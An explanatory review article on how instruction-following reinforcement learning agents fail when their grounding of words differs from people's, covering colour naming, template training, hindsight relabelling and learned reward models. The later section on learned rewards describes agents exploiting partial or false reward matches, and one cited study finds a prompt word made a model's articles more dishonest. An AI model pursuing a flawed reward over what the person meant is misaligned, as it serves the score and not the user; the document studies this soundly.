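# How instruction-following agents fare when people and agents use words differently

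## What does it mean for a person and an agent to have different vocabularies?

An instruction-following agent is a computer program, sometimes controlling a robot, that acts on requests given in ordinary words or formal symbols. Examples include household robots that fetch objects on command and software that fills in web forms for its user. Developers mostly build such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions and receives a numerical score for the results, or imitation learning, in which it copies recordings of the task done well. Both methods usually assume that each word of an instruction means the same thing to the person and the agent. This assumption fails when there is a vocabulary mismatch, meaning that the person and the agent have different words or mean different things by the same words.

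### The red ball

Suppose a person in a playroom tells a robot, "bring the red ball". A red ball and an orange ball lie on the floor. The robot is the agent. The state is how everything is arranged at a given moment, including where the balls lie, where the arm is and what the gripper holds. An action is one thing the robot can do next, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper. The policy is the robot's rule for picking actions. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) writes it in the standard way as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. An instruction-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), also depends on the instruction g, so the robot can behave differently in the same room when given different instructions. The reward function scores the agent during training. In the simulated tabletop world of Röder and Eppe's *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning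 to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (2022), the agent receives 0 at each step where the state meets the instruction's condition and −1 at every other step, so it does best by reaching such a state quickly.

If the robot's "red" also covers orange and the orange ball is nearer, the robot brings the orange ball. It makes this mistake even though its motors work and the instruction was in plain English. By its own classification, it has done the job. If its own colour detector had supplied the reward in training, bringing the orange ball would have earned the full reward.

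Grounding, the link from a word to what it stands for, can be treated as a function that takes a word or a whole instruction and returns the set of situations it describes. The person has one such function, H(w), and the agent has another, A(w). H("red") contains every situation in which the object is one the person would call red. A("red") contains all of those situations and also those in which the object is orange. The two vocabularies match on a word when H(w) = A(w). They mismatch when the sets differ, or when one of the functions returns nothing. Because the two sets for "red" differ only over orange objects, the mismatch goes unnoticed in any room without them, and how much harm it does depends on how often an orange ball is within reach.

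### Where a grounding comes from

*The Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 1990 paper by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, did much to spread the idea that symbols need such a link. Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He compared the task to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads to more characters and never to a thing in the world. He argued that a program that manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position, and that whatever its symbols mean is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads. He proposed making the link through perception. The system would learn a detector for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, which look similar, and "horse" would be the name of whatever the detector picks out.

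Harnad's account also suggests how the robot could have learned its meaning of "red". A detector only has to separate a category from the alternatives it meets. In a training room stocked with red, green and blue balls, a boundary almost anywhere between red and green works equally well, and the robot is never penalized for counting orange as red. It then has a causal link from the light on its camera to the word, much as Harnad wanted, and still brings the wrong ball. Harnad's problem is whether symbols connect to the world at all, but vocabularies can still differ once they do, because a person and a robot can connect the same word to different things. This can also happen when people make the connections by hand. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) describes Shakey, a mobile robot of the early 1970s whose programmers carefully mapped its symbols to the world. The words of such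 a robot mean what its programmers chose, and the person giving it orders may be someone else who uses them differently.

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, expected little trouble with everyday words, because people largely agree on them and detectors can learn from large collections of crowd-labelled data. Colour names offer a partial check. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed colour chips from a classic human naming study to six vision-language models, which take in both images and text. On 111 saturated, typical chips, the models agreed with human data 83 to 100 per cent of the time. On the full set of 330 chips, agreement fell to between 64 and 83 per cent, but this comparison was with two computational models of human naming rather than with people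 themselves.

Agreement is therefore good in the middle of a category and much weaker away from it. Orange was among the more tightly applied names in a larger set of 957 colours, so the playroom robot is an illustration rather than a typical product. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes people's own categories as graded, with colours near a boundary belonging partly to several categories. A fuller version of H and A would return degrees of membership, and a slight disagreement at the edge of "red" would hardly count as a mismatch.

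### Four ways to differ

In the simplest case, the person uses a word that never occurred in the agent's training. If the person asks for the vermilion ball, for example, H("vermilion") is a well-defined set but A("vermilion") is undefined. A system that works on formal symbols will typically stop with an error. A neural policy usually won't, because it can turn almost any string of words into numbers and produce some action, so the only sign of the missing word may be odd behaviour.

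A known word can also pick out different things for the two parties. The playroom robot is one case, and Röder and Eppe give another, in which a robot's object detector mistakes a red apple for a tomato. A person can at least point to the right fruit, which is harder to do with the subjective words that people use to steer language models. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) studied such words in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*. They define a word's "operational semantics" as the way a model changes its output when the word is added to the prompt, which amounts to inferring A(w) from behaviour. For each word, their method estimates the shift in the model's internal representation that would imitate this effect. It then finds pairs of words with similar shifts, and human annotators or a stronger language model judge whether a person would expect the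 two words to go together. The method then tests the unexpected pairs with real prompts.

Adding "enthusiastic" to the prompt made articles by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, more "dishonest" 97 per cent of the time. This figure compares two outputs and does not mean that 97 per cent of the articles were lies. The word pair is also one of the more striking results of a search designed to find bad pairs. Of the pairs that the method flagged for this model in this setting, 23 per cent held up on more than 90 per cent of prompts, compared with none for a baseline that ignored the model's internals. A behavioural measure cannot show whether the model gives a word a different meaning or follows the instruction clumsily, though a person who wanted enthusiasm and got exaggeration has the same complaint either way.

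Two vocabularies may instead divide the same things into broader or narrower categories. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that one model, GLM4.1V, called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 separated light blues from dark ones and people had a distinct name for each. Someone who asks for the navy ball and not the sky-blue one is relying on a distinction that GLM4.1V does not make. A model that uses more names does not necessarily use them more consistently, though. About half of Qwen2.5's answers went beyond the 21 terms common to all the models, but only two of its colour names had at least one chip that drew the same answer in all 100 trials, compared with 24 for GLM4.1V.

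Vocabularies can also differ in the size of the actions they name. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how language is used to train and run agents, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) contrast "make coffee", an extended skill, with "go to the kitchen", an intermediate goal, and "close the gripper", a motor command. An agent that learned only commands like "close the gripper" has no single action that corresponds to "make coffee", even if it can perform every movement required.

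The most serious difference in vocabulary arises when the agent lacks a concept. Suppose a person asks a robot for the dog's ball. If the robot's state records only colours, shapes and positions, it contains no information about ownership, so the robot can't connect any word to that concept. A word like "vermilion" is easier because the robot already represents hue and could learn the word from a few examples. PRESCA, the system in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, starts with a partial list of shared concepts and learns a missing one by grounding it in the agent's own representation of the state. This can work only if the representation contains the relevant information.

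Missing concepts are also hard to notice. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that when an agent interprets something other than words, such as a demonstration, it may explain it using only concepts it already has. If a person keeps fetching the dog's toys to show a robot what to fetch, and the toys all happen to be red, the robot may learn "red" instead. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyse a related error in inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers what someone wants from what they do. They show that ignoring the concepts the person was using can make the agent systematically wrong about the person's values.

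### How much agreement is enough?

No two people share every grounding, yet people still understand each other. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) reproduces the descriptions that three annotators wrote after watching the same video of a robot in a simulated kitchen. One wrote of a "round table with tablecloth", another of "the table", and the third of "the gray table". An agent that links all three phrases to the same table has no mismatch, even though the wording differs.

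*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people get by despite such differences. It is the usual source for the idea of common ground, the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people rely on when they do anything together. Clark and Brennan use "grounding" in their own sense, to mean the joint work by which speaker and listener come to believe that the listener has understood. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. In a recorded conversation that they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "Have a car?", Alan says "Yeah", and she then answers no. Until she checked, Alan had uttered the question but had not succeeded in asking it. Both sides aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes", which is a much weaker standard than H(w) = A(w). The robot's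 "red" meets that standard when there is only one ball in the room, but not once there is also an orange ball on the floor. If the robot then sets off without speaking, the person has no evidence of how it took the instruction until it reaches for the wrong thing.

It is harder to say what counts as sufficient when people don't agree on what a word means even in typical cases. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) imagine a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The agent produces bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons, but the requester had pictured less text and bolder shapes that would make a child curious. Both posters fit the request. Subramonyam and colleagues call this difference conceptual misalignment. The two sides' interpretations can differ in which attributes of the poster are relevant, what values those attributes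 should take, how they depend on one another and which matter most. The two sides can agree on which poster is meant, who will look at it and what the request was, and still interpret "appealing" differently.

The case is invented and the framework is conceptual, so neither shows how often this happens. Treating H as the standard and A as the source of error is fair for the red ball, but less so for the poster, where the agent's reading is as defensible as the person's. The person's reading takes priority only because it is their poster. An evaluator who marked the cartoon version as a failure would be scoring it against a preference that the person's words did not express.

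### Troubles that look like mismatch

Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, rightly complain that researchers use these three terms inconsistently. Röder and Eppe, for instance, define an ambiguous instruction as an underspecified one. The terms are worth keeping distinct because the problems they describe have different remedies.

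An instruction is ambiguous if it has several readings open to anyone who speaks the language. "Give me the item on the right" may refer to the speaker's right or the hearer's, and a human colleague could stumble over it as easily as a robot. When the trouble is a robot's private notion of "red", a human colleague sees nothing odd in the sentence. Underspecification means that the speaker left something out. "Grasp the cube" does not settle which of two cubes to take, and "cook an egg", one of Lindes and Skiker's examples, leaves open whether to boil, fry or poach it. Every word may mean the same to both parties here, and a further detail repairs the instruction. Under a mismatch, further detail may repair nothing, since the agent can misread the added words as well. (Sun and colleagues would count a request for "the apple" among several apples as ambiguity, because the phrase fits more than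 one object. The label matters less than the remedy.)

Inability is also distinct from a difference in vocabulary, as when a robot identifies the right ball but its gripper slips. In a refusal, the agent understands the words as the person does but declines the request, perhaps because of safety training. Röder and Eppe add slips of the tongue, where the person says "red" but wanted green.

Real failures can combine several of these problems. "Can you clean this messy area later?", from Sun and colleagues' list of examples, combines two vague phrases with the chance that the robot cannot clean a very messy area at all. In the playroom, a robot that brings the orange ball may count orange as "red", may have ignored the colour word and taken the nearest ball, or may have aimed for the red ball and knocked into the orange one. The success rate is the same in each case, so separating them takes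 extra checks. If the robot fetches the red ball when someone points at it, its arm can do the task. If its detector labels the orange ball "red" when nothing else is in view, the grounding is at fault. If a second person, given the same sentence in the same room, also hesitates, the fault lies at least partly in the instruction. A study that changes the words and reports only a fall in success has shown that the wording affects the agent, but not which of these failures it measured.

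## How are agents trained to follow instructions in ordinary language?

An agent learns its grounding A(w) for each word during training, and the source of that grounding differs among the main training methods. In simple simulated worlds, it comes from a program that checks whether the agent carried out the instruction. Robots that learn by imitation get it from people who described recorded movements, and some newer agents get part of it from a language model. The person who later instructs the agent usually had no part in its training, so the agent can master everything it was trained on and still use a word differently from that person.

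### The training objective

Most reinforcement learning methods for this problem share one objective, which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAIL*, state in its standard form. With g for the instruction, the policy π should maximize

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀, g) + γ·r(s₁, a₁, g) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂, g) + … ]

Here r(s, a, g) is the reward for taking action a in state s under instruction g. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for fetching the ball is worth about 0.90 if it arrives after 10 steps and about 0.67 if it arrives after 40. E is the average over starting positions, chance events and instructions, which the training program draws at random. Each instruction has its own reward function. In the playroom, "bring the red ball" and "bring the blue ball" give rewards for different outcomes in the same room, and a single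 network has to get high rewards under both.

The objective is an average over instructions, so how much a word matters depends on how often it occurs. If "vermilion" appears in one training instruction out of a thousand, and the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always gets the word wrong loses at most 0.001 in average reward. Training therefore gives the agent almost no incentive to learn such a word.

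The formula also contains the wording of the instruction but nothing about the speaker. Xie and colleagues make this explicit by stipulating that each instruction "uniquely specifies a task". A sentence therefore cannot specify more than one task, although different sentences may specify the same one. If two people disagree about which shades count as "red", r(s, a, g) can match only one person's usage.

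### One episode in a grid world

BabyAI is a widely used research platform in which an agent moves around a grid of rooms, doors, keys and balls and follows short English commands. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) uses a small world of this type, a room of ten squares by ten that holds ten objects. Each object has a type, a colour, a shade and a size, which gives 300 possible objects.

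At the start of an episode, the program picks a target and puts its attributes into a template to produce a sentence such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball." The agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it. Its network takes in this patch and the sentence, then estimates how much future reward each of four actions would bring: going forward, turning left, turning right or picking something up. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to explore. When it picks up an object, a programmed check f(s, g) returns a reward of 1 if the object fits the sentence and 0 if it does not. The episode ends there, or after 40 steps if the agent has picked up nothing. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the rewards that followed.

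The programmers settled every question of meaning before training began. They chose the words that the templates can produce, so the agent never gets a request for an "azure" ball. They also wrote the check, which can use the list of attributes that went into the sentence instead of the picture, so it is never wrong by its own standard. The agent starts with no meaning for "blue" and has to learn one from the ones and zeros that the check returns.

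Those rewards of one or zero test the words of a sentence only in combination. Cideron and colleagues calculated that, on average, 1.7 attributes are enough to single out the right object in a room. An agent that never learned "tiny" could often still find the tiny light blue ball by its colour and type and collect the full reward. Success in such a world is therefore decent evidence that the agent uses the sentence, but weaker evidence that it understands each word as the programmers do.

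*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the early research it reviewed used language generated from a simple grammar and a small vocabulary. Such sentences are easy to produce and keep the problem manageable. Reinforcement learning also needs an enormous number of attempts, which made instructions written by people impractical for much of this research. This practice has continued, and Xie and colleagues tested their 2025 method on BabyAI, with about 6,000 template tasks such as "put the gray box in front of you next to the blue key". An agent can score well on all of these tasks without ever encountering a sentence written by a person, so its score doesn't measure how well it would handle people's own wording.

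Even with clean sentences and a perfect check, learning from scratch is slow, because an agent that wanders at random almost never picks up the right object. In the environment used by Cideron and colleagues, a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time after five million steps. Most of the methods researchers have added to the basic recipe compensate for this shortage of reward, and several also change where the agent's meanings come from.

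### Learning the commands first

One approach teaches the agent what commands mean before it has to carry them out. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa, 2017) applied this approach to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a skull before earning any points. A3C, a strong learning algorithm of the time, consistently scored zero after 72 hours and more than 200 million frames of play.

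Kaplan and colleagues wrote a short list of commands, such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Get the key". They played through the game several times and saved about 15,000 frames for training. A hand-written program located the objects on the screen and listed which commands each run of frames satisfied. They used these labels to train a network that turns a pair of frames into one vector and a command into another. The network classifies the command as fulfilled if the dot product of the two vectors is positive. The agent then played the game with an ordered list of commands. Each time the network classified the current command as fulfilled, the agent received a small extra reward and moved on to the next command.

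After 10 million frames, the agent scored 500 points, compared with 76 for the best other published method. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the leading entry on a public scoreboard. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since only their agent had instructions. They also cite an agent that had no instructions but received a bonus for novelty, and reached 6,600 points after 100 million frames.

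Kaplan and colleagues describe the first stage as "agreeing upon terms with the human providing instruction", but all the terms came from the human side. The same three people wrote the commands, the program that labelled the frames and the list of orders that the agent later received. "Go to the center of the room" meant whatever region their program counted as the centre, and the agent had no way to object or ask. A mismatch between how these three instructors and the agent used words was therefore unlikely. Kaplan and colleagues hoped that robots built this way could one day take instructions from any human and not just from expert programmers, but new instructors would have had no part in setting the terms.

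They did check whether the network had learned more than a set of screen positions. They removed every frame of the game's second room from the training data, and the network's error rate on a playthrough that included this room stayed as low as before, so it had evidently learned something about ladders in general. However, the same labelling program supplied the correct answers for this test, so the test measured how well the network agreed with the program, not with other players.

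### Relabelling failed episodes

Hindsight relabelling turns an agent's failures into training examples. If an agent is asked for a red ball and brings a green key, the episode still demonstrates how to fetch a green key. The original technique, Hindsight Experience Replay, dealt with goals that were positions in space. After a failure, the algorithm stores a second copy of the episode, replaces the goal with the position the agent reached, and treats the copy as a success. When goals are sentences, someone has to describe what the agent did, and the technique has no built-in way to produce a sentence from a situation.

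HIGhER, a method from Cideron and colleagues, learns to describe the final states an agent reaches. Whenever the agent succeeds, the algorithm saves the final state with the instruction, and a second network trains on these pairs to produce an instruction from a final state. After 1,000 successes, the algorithm starts to relabel the agent's failures with instructions from this network. The network gets only about 18 per cent of whole instructions right at that point, but the agent still starts to improve. As it succeeds more often, the network gets more training examples and becomes more accurate. After five million steps the network was right 78 per cent of the time, and the agent did nearly as well as one whose failures a perfect expert had relabelled.

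That result depends on the agent's tolerance for wrong labels, which Cideron and colleagues tested separately. They had a program relabel failures correctly, then swap each attribute word for a wrong one with a fixed probability. With a 50 per cent chance of a swap, only about 6 per cent of the labels had all four words right, yet the agent still performed 80 per cent as well as one with perfect labels. Even with an 80 per cent chance of a swap, it beat the agent that learned without relabelling.

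The errors in this experiment were random, so "blue" was still attached to blue things more often than chance, and the errors could partly cancel across thousands of episodes. The agent also kept receiving correct rewards for its original instructions. The experiment did not test consistent errors, such as a describer calling every orange ball "red", which more episodes would only reinforce. Consistent errors are closer to what happens when two vocabularies differ, so the result does not show that wrong words hardly matter.

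HIGhER takes all its words from the instructions in successful episodes, so it cannot teach the agent a word that the environment's instruction templates lack. Cideron and colleagues add that it cannot express a prohibition, such as "Do not pick the red ball", or a choice between two objects, because neither is apparent from a single final state.

### Copying demonstrations

Imitation learning uses no reward. Each recorded demonstration is paired with a sentence, and the learner makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by adjusting its policy to maximize the sum of log π(a|s, g) over all recorded steps. If the recordings paired with "bring the red ball" show someone reaching for red balls, the agent learns to reach for red balls when it receives that sentence.

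Agents trained on recorded demonstrations learn what words mean from the instructions that people matched to the recordings. ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated homes, has 8,055 expert demonstrations and about 25,000 instructions that human annotators wrote for them. Many read like real speech. One directs the agent to the "other side of couch", to the right of the table and short of the door. No check establishes what "other side" means, so the agent has to learn it from the words the annotator chose for that recording and from similar examples. The agent also gets few chances to see the same instruction twice. The training set that Xie and colleagues assembled from ALFRED had 97,896 trajectories and 53,442 different instructions, or fewer than two trajectories per instruction on average.

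A plain imitation learner succeeded in 88 per cent of the training tasks and 47 per cent of the validation tasks on the part of ALFRED where the agent has to walk to a described place. The validation tasks varied in both scenes and instructions, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar wording alone. Xie and colleagues also mixed 30,000 trajectories from a randomly moving agent into the training set to simulate messy real-world data, and this handicaps a learner that copies all the behaviour in its training data.

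Most current general-purpose robot policies grew out of this approach. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a pretrained vision-language model, which has already linked many words to pictures, and then learns from demonstrations which movements go with a given image and sentence. Its grounding therefore comes partly from the people who captioned images on the internet, who supplied much of what it learned about "red", and partly from the people who labelled the robot's demonstrations, who supplied most of what it learned about "put away".

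### Too many ways to ask

People phrase the same request in many ways, and agents need more training data to handle this variety. Xie and colleagues measured this effect in a deliberately simple experiment. A simulated agent had to walk to one of ten places in a grid. It received numbers instead of sentences, and a hidden random table assigned each number to a place. The researchers varied how many numbers were in use, from 1 to 512, while keeping the training data at 1,024 random trajectories. With fewer than 16 numbers, the agent usually reached the right place. As more numbers were used, its success fell steeply, although there were never more than ten places to go. Doubling the size of the network did not solve the problem.

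The numbers stand in for synonyms. With 512 of them, the agent has an average of two trajectories to learn each one from, and learning that number 17 means the north-east corner doesn't help it learn what number 18 means. Ordinary sentences are easier to learn because phrasings such as "bring the red ball" and "fetch the red ball" share most of their words. The experiment is best read as the worst case, in which every new phrasing is a new word.

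Xie and colleagues call this problem "task ambiguity". The term is a little misleading, because each number has exactly one meaning and the difficulty is that the agent cannot yet tell the numbers apart. Let Q(s, a, g) be the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s under instruction g. In their definition, two instructions have different meanings if their Q-values differ by at least some threshold δ on average, under a policy that does nearly as well as possible. They have the same meaning if the average difference is at most δ/2. Two sentences are therefore synonyms when the same behaviour earns similar rewards under both, whether or not any speaker would treat them as synonyms.

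The definition leads to an estimate of how much data the agent needs. To tell M tasks apart with a probability of error no greater than η, C·log(3M²/η)/δ² training samples are enough, where C is a constant. The number of tasks appears inside a logarithm, so adding tasks increases the requirement slowly. Small differences in reward increase it much more, because halving δ quadruples the number of samples. Requests for "the red ball" and "the small red ball" earn the same reward in most rooms, so the agent will need a great deal of data to learn that they differ.

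The proposed remedy, DAIL, has two parts. First, the agent estimates the whole distribution of rewards that could follow an action, not just the average. If one instruction reliably leads to a reward of 0.5 and another leads to 1 or 0 with equal chance, the averages are the same but the distributions differ, so the agent can still tell the instructions apart. Second, DAIL trains the agent's internal representations so that an instruction lies close to trajectories that carry it out and far from others.

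On BabyAI tasks held out of training, DAIL succeeded 82 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for CQL, the standard algorithm it builds on, and 74 per cent for plain imitation. The gain was largest on tasks where the agent had to put one object next to another, where success rose from 28 to 49 per cent. On the ALFRED validation tasks, DAIL reached 57 per cent, ten points above plain imitation. All these results come from simulators. They show that the agent became better at distinguishing between the instructions in its data, but the method does not change what the instructions mean in those data.

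### Borrowing meanings from a language model

An agent does not have to learn every word from its own rewards or demonstrations if a language model can supply some of the meaning. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used a language model this way for cooperative games, where the score alone often does not identify the behaviour a human partner would expect. In their toy game, Alice can see which of five balls carry a reward and Bob cannot. Alice can only say a number from 1 to 5, and Bob then picks up a ball or quits. The pair can get a perfect score whether "3" means ball 3 or ball 5, as long as both use the same code. Agents that train together often settle on a code that no person would guess.

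Their method, InstructRL, gives the agent an instruction such as "I should select the same number as my partner". A program describes the current situation in words, and a language model estimates how probable each action is, given the instruction and the description. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λ·log p(a)

where p(a) is the language model's estimate and λ sets how much it counts. An action that the language model finds unlikely receives a penalty. When several codes earn exactly the same reward, even a small penalty is enough to choose between them. With the instruction, Alice and Bob arrived at the natural code in all ten training runs. The language model, GPT-J, was too weak to work out when Bob should quit, and the agent learned that part from the reward.

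Hu and Sadigh then used Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. Experienced players often use colour hints for cards to play and rank hints for cards to save, but the reverse works just as well. Agents instructed to use one convention or the other learned to follow it most of the time. They scored close to 24 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, about the same as agents without instructions.

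Ten people then played with the agents. Those who had read the instruction used to train their partner averaged 18.7 points and lost one game in ten. Those who played with the same type of agent without reading the instruction averaged 7.8 points and lost six games, no better than people paired with an agent trained without an instruction (9.8 points and five losses). The samples are small and the margins of error wide, but the difference is large. Training had fixed the agents' behaviour before the games began, and the instruction helped because people could read it and adapt to the agent.

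In this arrangement, the meaning of "play those specific cards" comes from GPT-3.5, the language model in the Hanabi experiments, and indirectly from the people who wrote its training text. This meaning is probably closer to a typical player's usage than one learned from rewards. But the model receives the game only as phrases that Hu and Sadigh wrote. They described all five colour hints as "hint color to my partner", so the model could not favour a red hint over a blue one. After a hint about cards A and C, it also gave a 4 per cent probability to playing card B and less than 0.01 per cent to cards further along, though nothing in the rules justifies the difference. Hu and Sadigh therefore discarded the exact probabilities and kept only whether "yes" was likelier than "no". They also spent some effort tuning the wording of the instructions, although they report that simpler wordings worked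 too.

Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Select-to-Act*, also start from a pretrained language model, but use it to decide which sentence matters at a given moment. Their agent plays *Read to Fight Monsters*, a grid game that comes with a document of tips for winning. The language model stays fixed during training and turns each sentence into a vector, which a small trainable network adapts to the game. Every ten steps, a policy called the selector compares the sentences with the current state and picks one. A second policy, the executor, chooses moves guided by that sentence. The two policies learn together from the game's rewards, helped by a network that learns to predict those rewards. The selector also receives a small bonus when the states that follow resemble the chosen sentence in the agent's internal representation.

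Select-to-Act, a recent agent, won more often than earlier methods in most settings, but its win rate still depended heavily on phrasing. In games with one monster, it won 99 per cent when task descriptions were in simplified language, 83 per cent when they were in natural language, and 79 per cent when the document's sentences were also shuffled. With two monsters, switching from simplified to natural descriptions cut its win rate from 60 to 30 per cent. A planner with direct access to the game's simulator won 83 per cent of two-monster games under every wording, so the games had not become harder. Results varied a good deal between training runs, especially with one monster, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

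### When a learned model pays the reward

All the reinforcement learning methods discussed so far, apart from the 2017 Atari agent, rely on an environment that can detect when the task is done. A programmer can write such a check for a grid world, but can hardly write one for "make the sofa look tidy". For instructions in formal symbols, a reward machine can provide the check. Researchers have therefore trained models to compare the agent's behaviour with the text and give a reward when they match. In the usual design that Luketina and colleagues describe, one network learns to link an instruction to the states or stretches of behaviour that fulfil it, and the policy learns from that network's output as its reward. In one variant, a network trains on examples of goal states and learns to distinguish them from the states that the agent visits, which are assumed not to be goals. The agent receives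 a reward for reaching states that the network cannot distinguish from the goal examples.

A learned reward model may ground words differently from the person giving the instruction. A false match occurs when the model rewards behaviour that the instruction does not describe. Suppose it gives 1.0 for bringing the red ball and 0.8 for bringing the orange one, because the two look alike. The orange ball is three steps away, the red ball is forty, and an episode ends on delivery. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.78 for the orange ball and 0.67 for the red. The policy that maximizes the objective therefore brings the orange ball every time, and a better learning algorithm would only find that policy sooner.

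Partial reward of this sort is hard to avoid. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) points out that reward models usually output either the cosine similarity between two vectors or a classifier's estimate of how likely they are to match. Both vary smoothly, so nearly correct behaviour scores nearly as high as correct behaviour. The paper treats an instruction as a set of constraints on which actions to take, which states to pass through and in what order, and calls behaviour that meets only some of them "partially matched". Even "cut down the tree" has two parts, and an agent that chops at something else satisfies one of them.

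They analysed how this affects actor-critic learning, in which one network chooses actions while another estimates their value. Write G for the average total reward of policies that reach the goal and L for that of policies that match only in part. Each policy update then has two components. One pushes towards the goal, with a strength proportional to (G − L) × P, where P is the current probability of following a policy that reaches it. The other pushes away from the goal, with a strength proportional to L. If the reward is 1 for success and 0.5 for a partial match, the push towards the goal is half as strong as it would be if partial matches earned nothing. If a partial match earns 0.9, the push is a tenth as strong. It is also weakest at the start of training, when P is tiny. In theory the agent still learns to reach the goal as long as G is larger than L, but this may take a long time.

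Huang and colleagues trained agents in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, using instructions taken from game forums. Their baseline combined a standard algorithm, PPO, with a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To this they added rewards from a real language-reward model trained on 5,000 clips labelled by crowd workers. They also built three simulated reward models that compared the agent's path with a stored list of correct paths, so that they could control the reward models' mistakes exactly. The learning score counts wins over the course of training, so a higher score means faster learning.

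| Reward added to PPO with curiosity | Learning score | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Simulated, full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Simulated, half pay for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Simulated, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Real learned model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

A perfect language reward did not significantly change the baseline's performance, and every version that rewarded partial matches made it much worse. When order no longer mattered, the agent kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, which was to walk left to the door. The door was nearby but locked, and the agent had not fetched the key. The real model did about as badly, although the agent's movements under it looked more like those under the rule that gave half the reward.

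Huang and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies were more encouraging because they compared language rewards with weak baselines. PPO without the curiosity bonus never solved a room, but adding the flawless language reward made it succeed. They also tested shortened instructions, because people often leave out what seems obvious. Skipping intermediate steps did no significant harm, but removing all mention of actions slowed learning and made it less predictable.

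The numbers come from a single game, and in the easiest of the three rooms the agents with language rewards learned faster than the baseline. Cideron and colleagues had earlier found partial credit useful in a grid world. One of their comparison agents received 0.25 for each attribute that its chosen object shared with the instruction, and it learned far faster than an agent rewarded only for a full match. The results probably differ because the partial rewards in Montezuma's Revenge lay along paths that led away from the key. In the grid world, picking up a wrong object ended the episode, and a fully correct object always earned more for much the same effort.

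The real reward model of 2023 is now dated. Huang and colleagues built it themselves because the open image-and-text models of the day handled the game's cartoon graphics poorly. Better vision should reduce some false matches, but the simulated models did harm without using vision at all, simply by rewarding the wrong things. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false matches were common during training with rewards from vision-language models. It also compared two artificial reward models, and the agent's final score dropped further with the one that rewarded failures than with the one that overlooked successes. This makes sense, since a false match gives the agent something wrong to pursue, while a missed success only withholds encouragement. Negation was one source of the errors. A reward model that ignores the "not" in "fetch a ball that is not blue" will reward the agent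 for fetching a blue ball.

Recent designs often keep the comparison with text but give it less weight. In Select-to-Act, the bonus for states that resemble the sentence has a weight of 0.01, while the estimate of the game's own reward has full weight. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent won less often when they either removed the bonus or raised its weight. This combination is possible only when the game itself reports who won.

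In another line of work, a language model writes the check as code. Tayal and colleagues trace this approach to Eureka, a 2024 system in which a language model drafts a reward function, reads a summary of how training went and revises the draft. Later systems refine the code without a full round of training for every revision, or work from recorded data alone. People can inspect and correct a check written as code. For example, if the code counts every hue below 40 degrees as red, it will reward the agent for the orange ball in every episode, but somebody reading the line can see the number and change it. Tayal and colleagues require such code to compile, run and accurately reflect the intended meaning of the original words. A computer can test the first two requirements automatically, but testing the third still takes someone who knows what the speaker meant by "red".

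## How are agents trained to follow symbolic instructions, and what if a symbol is detected wrongly?

Some agents take their instructions in a formal notation instead of English. The notation has fixed rules for combining symbols, which specify whether "coffee, then office" allows the agent to visit the office first, but they don't define what counts as "coffee". Separate software, usually a detector that the designers wrote or trained, determines that at every step, and most training methods assume it is always right.

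### Sketches and formulas

The loosest notation is the policy sketch, which Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. A sketch is a list of names for the parts of a task, such as "get coffee, go to office". The agent has a separate small policy for each name and runs these policies in order. Each policy learns when to hand over to the next. Nobody tells the agent what the names mean, and it receives a reward only for the whole task. But the same names recur in other sketches, such as "get coffee, go to kitchen", so the policy for "get coffee" has to work in every sketch that includes it.

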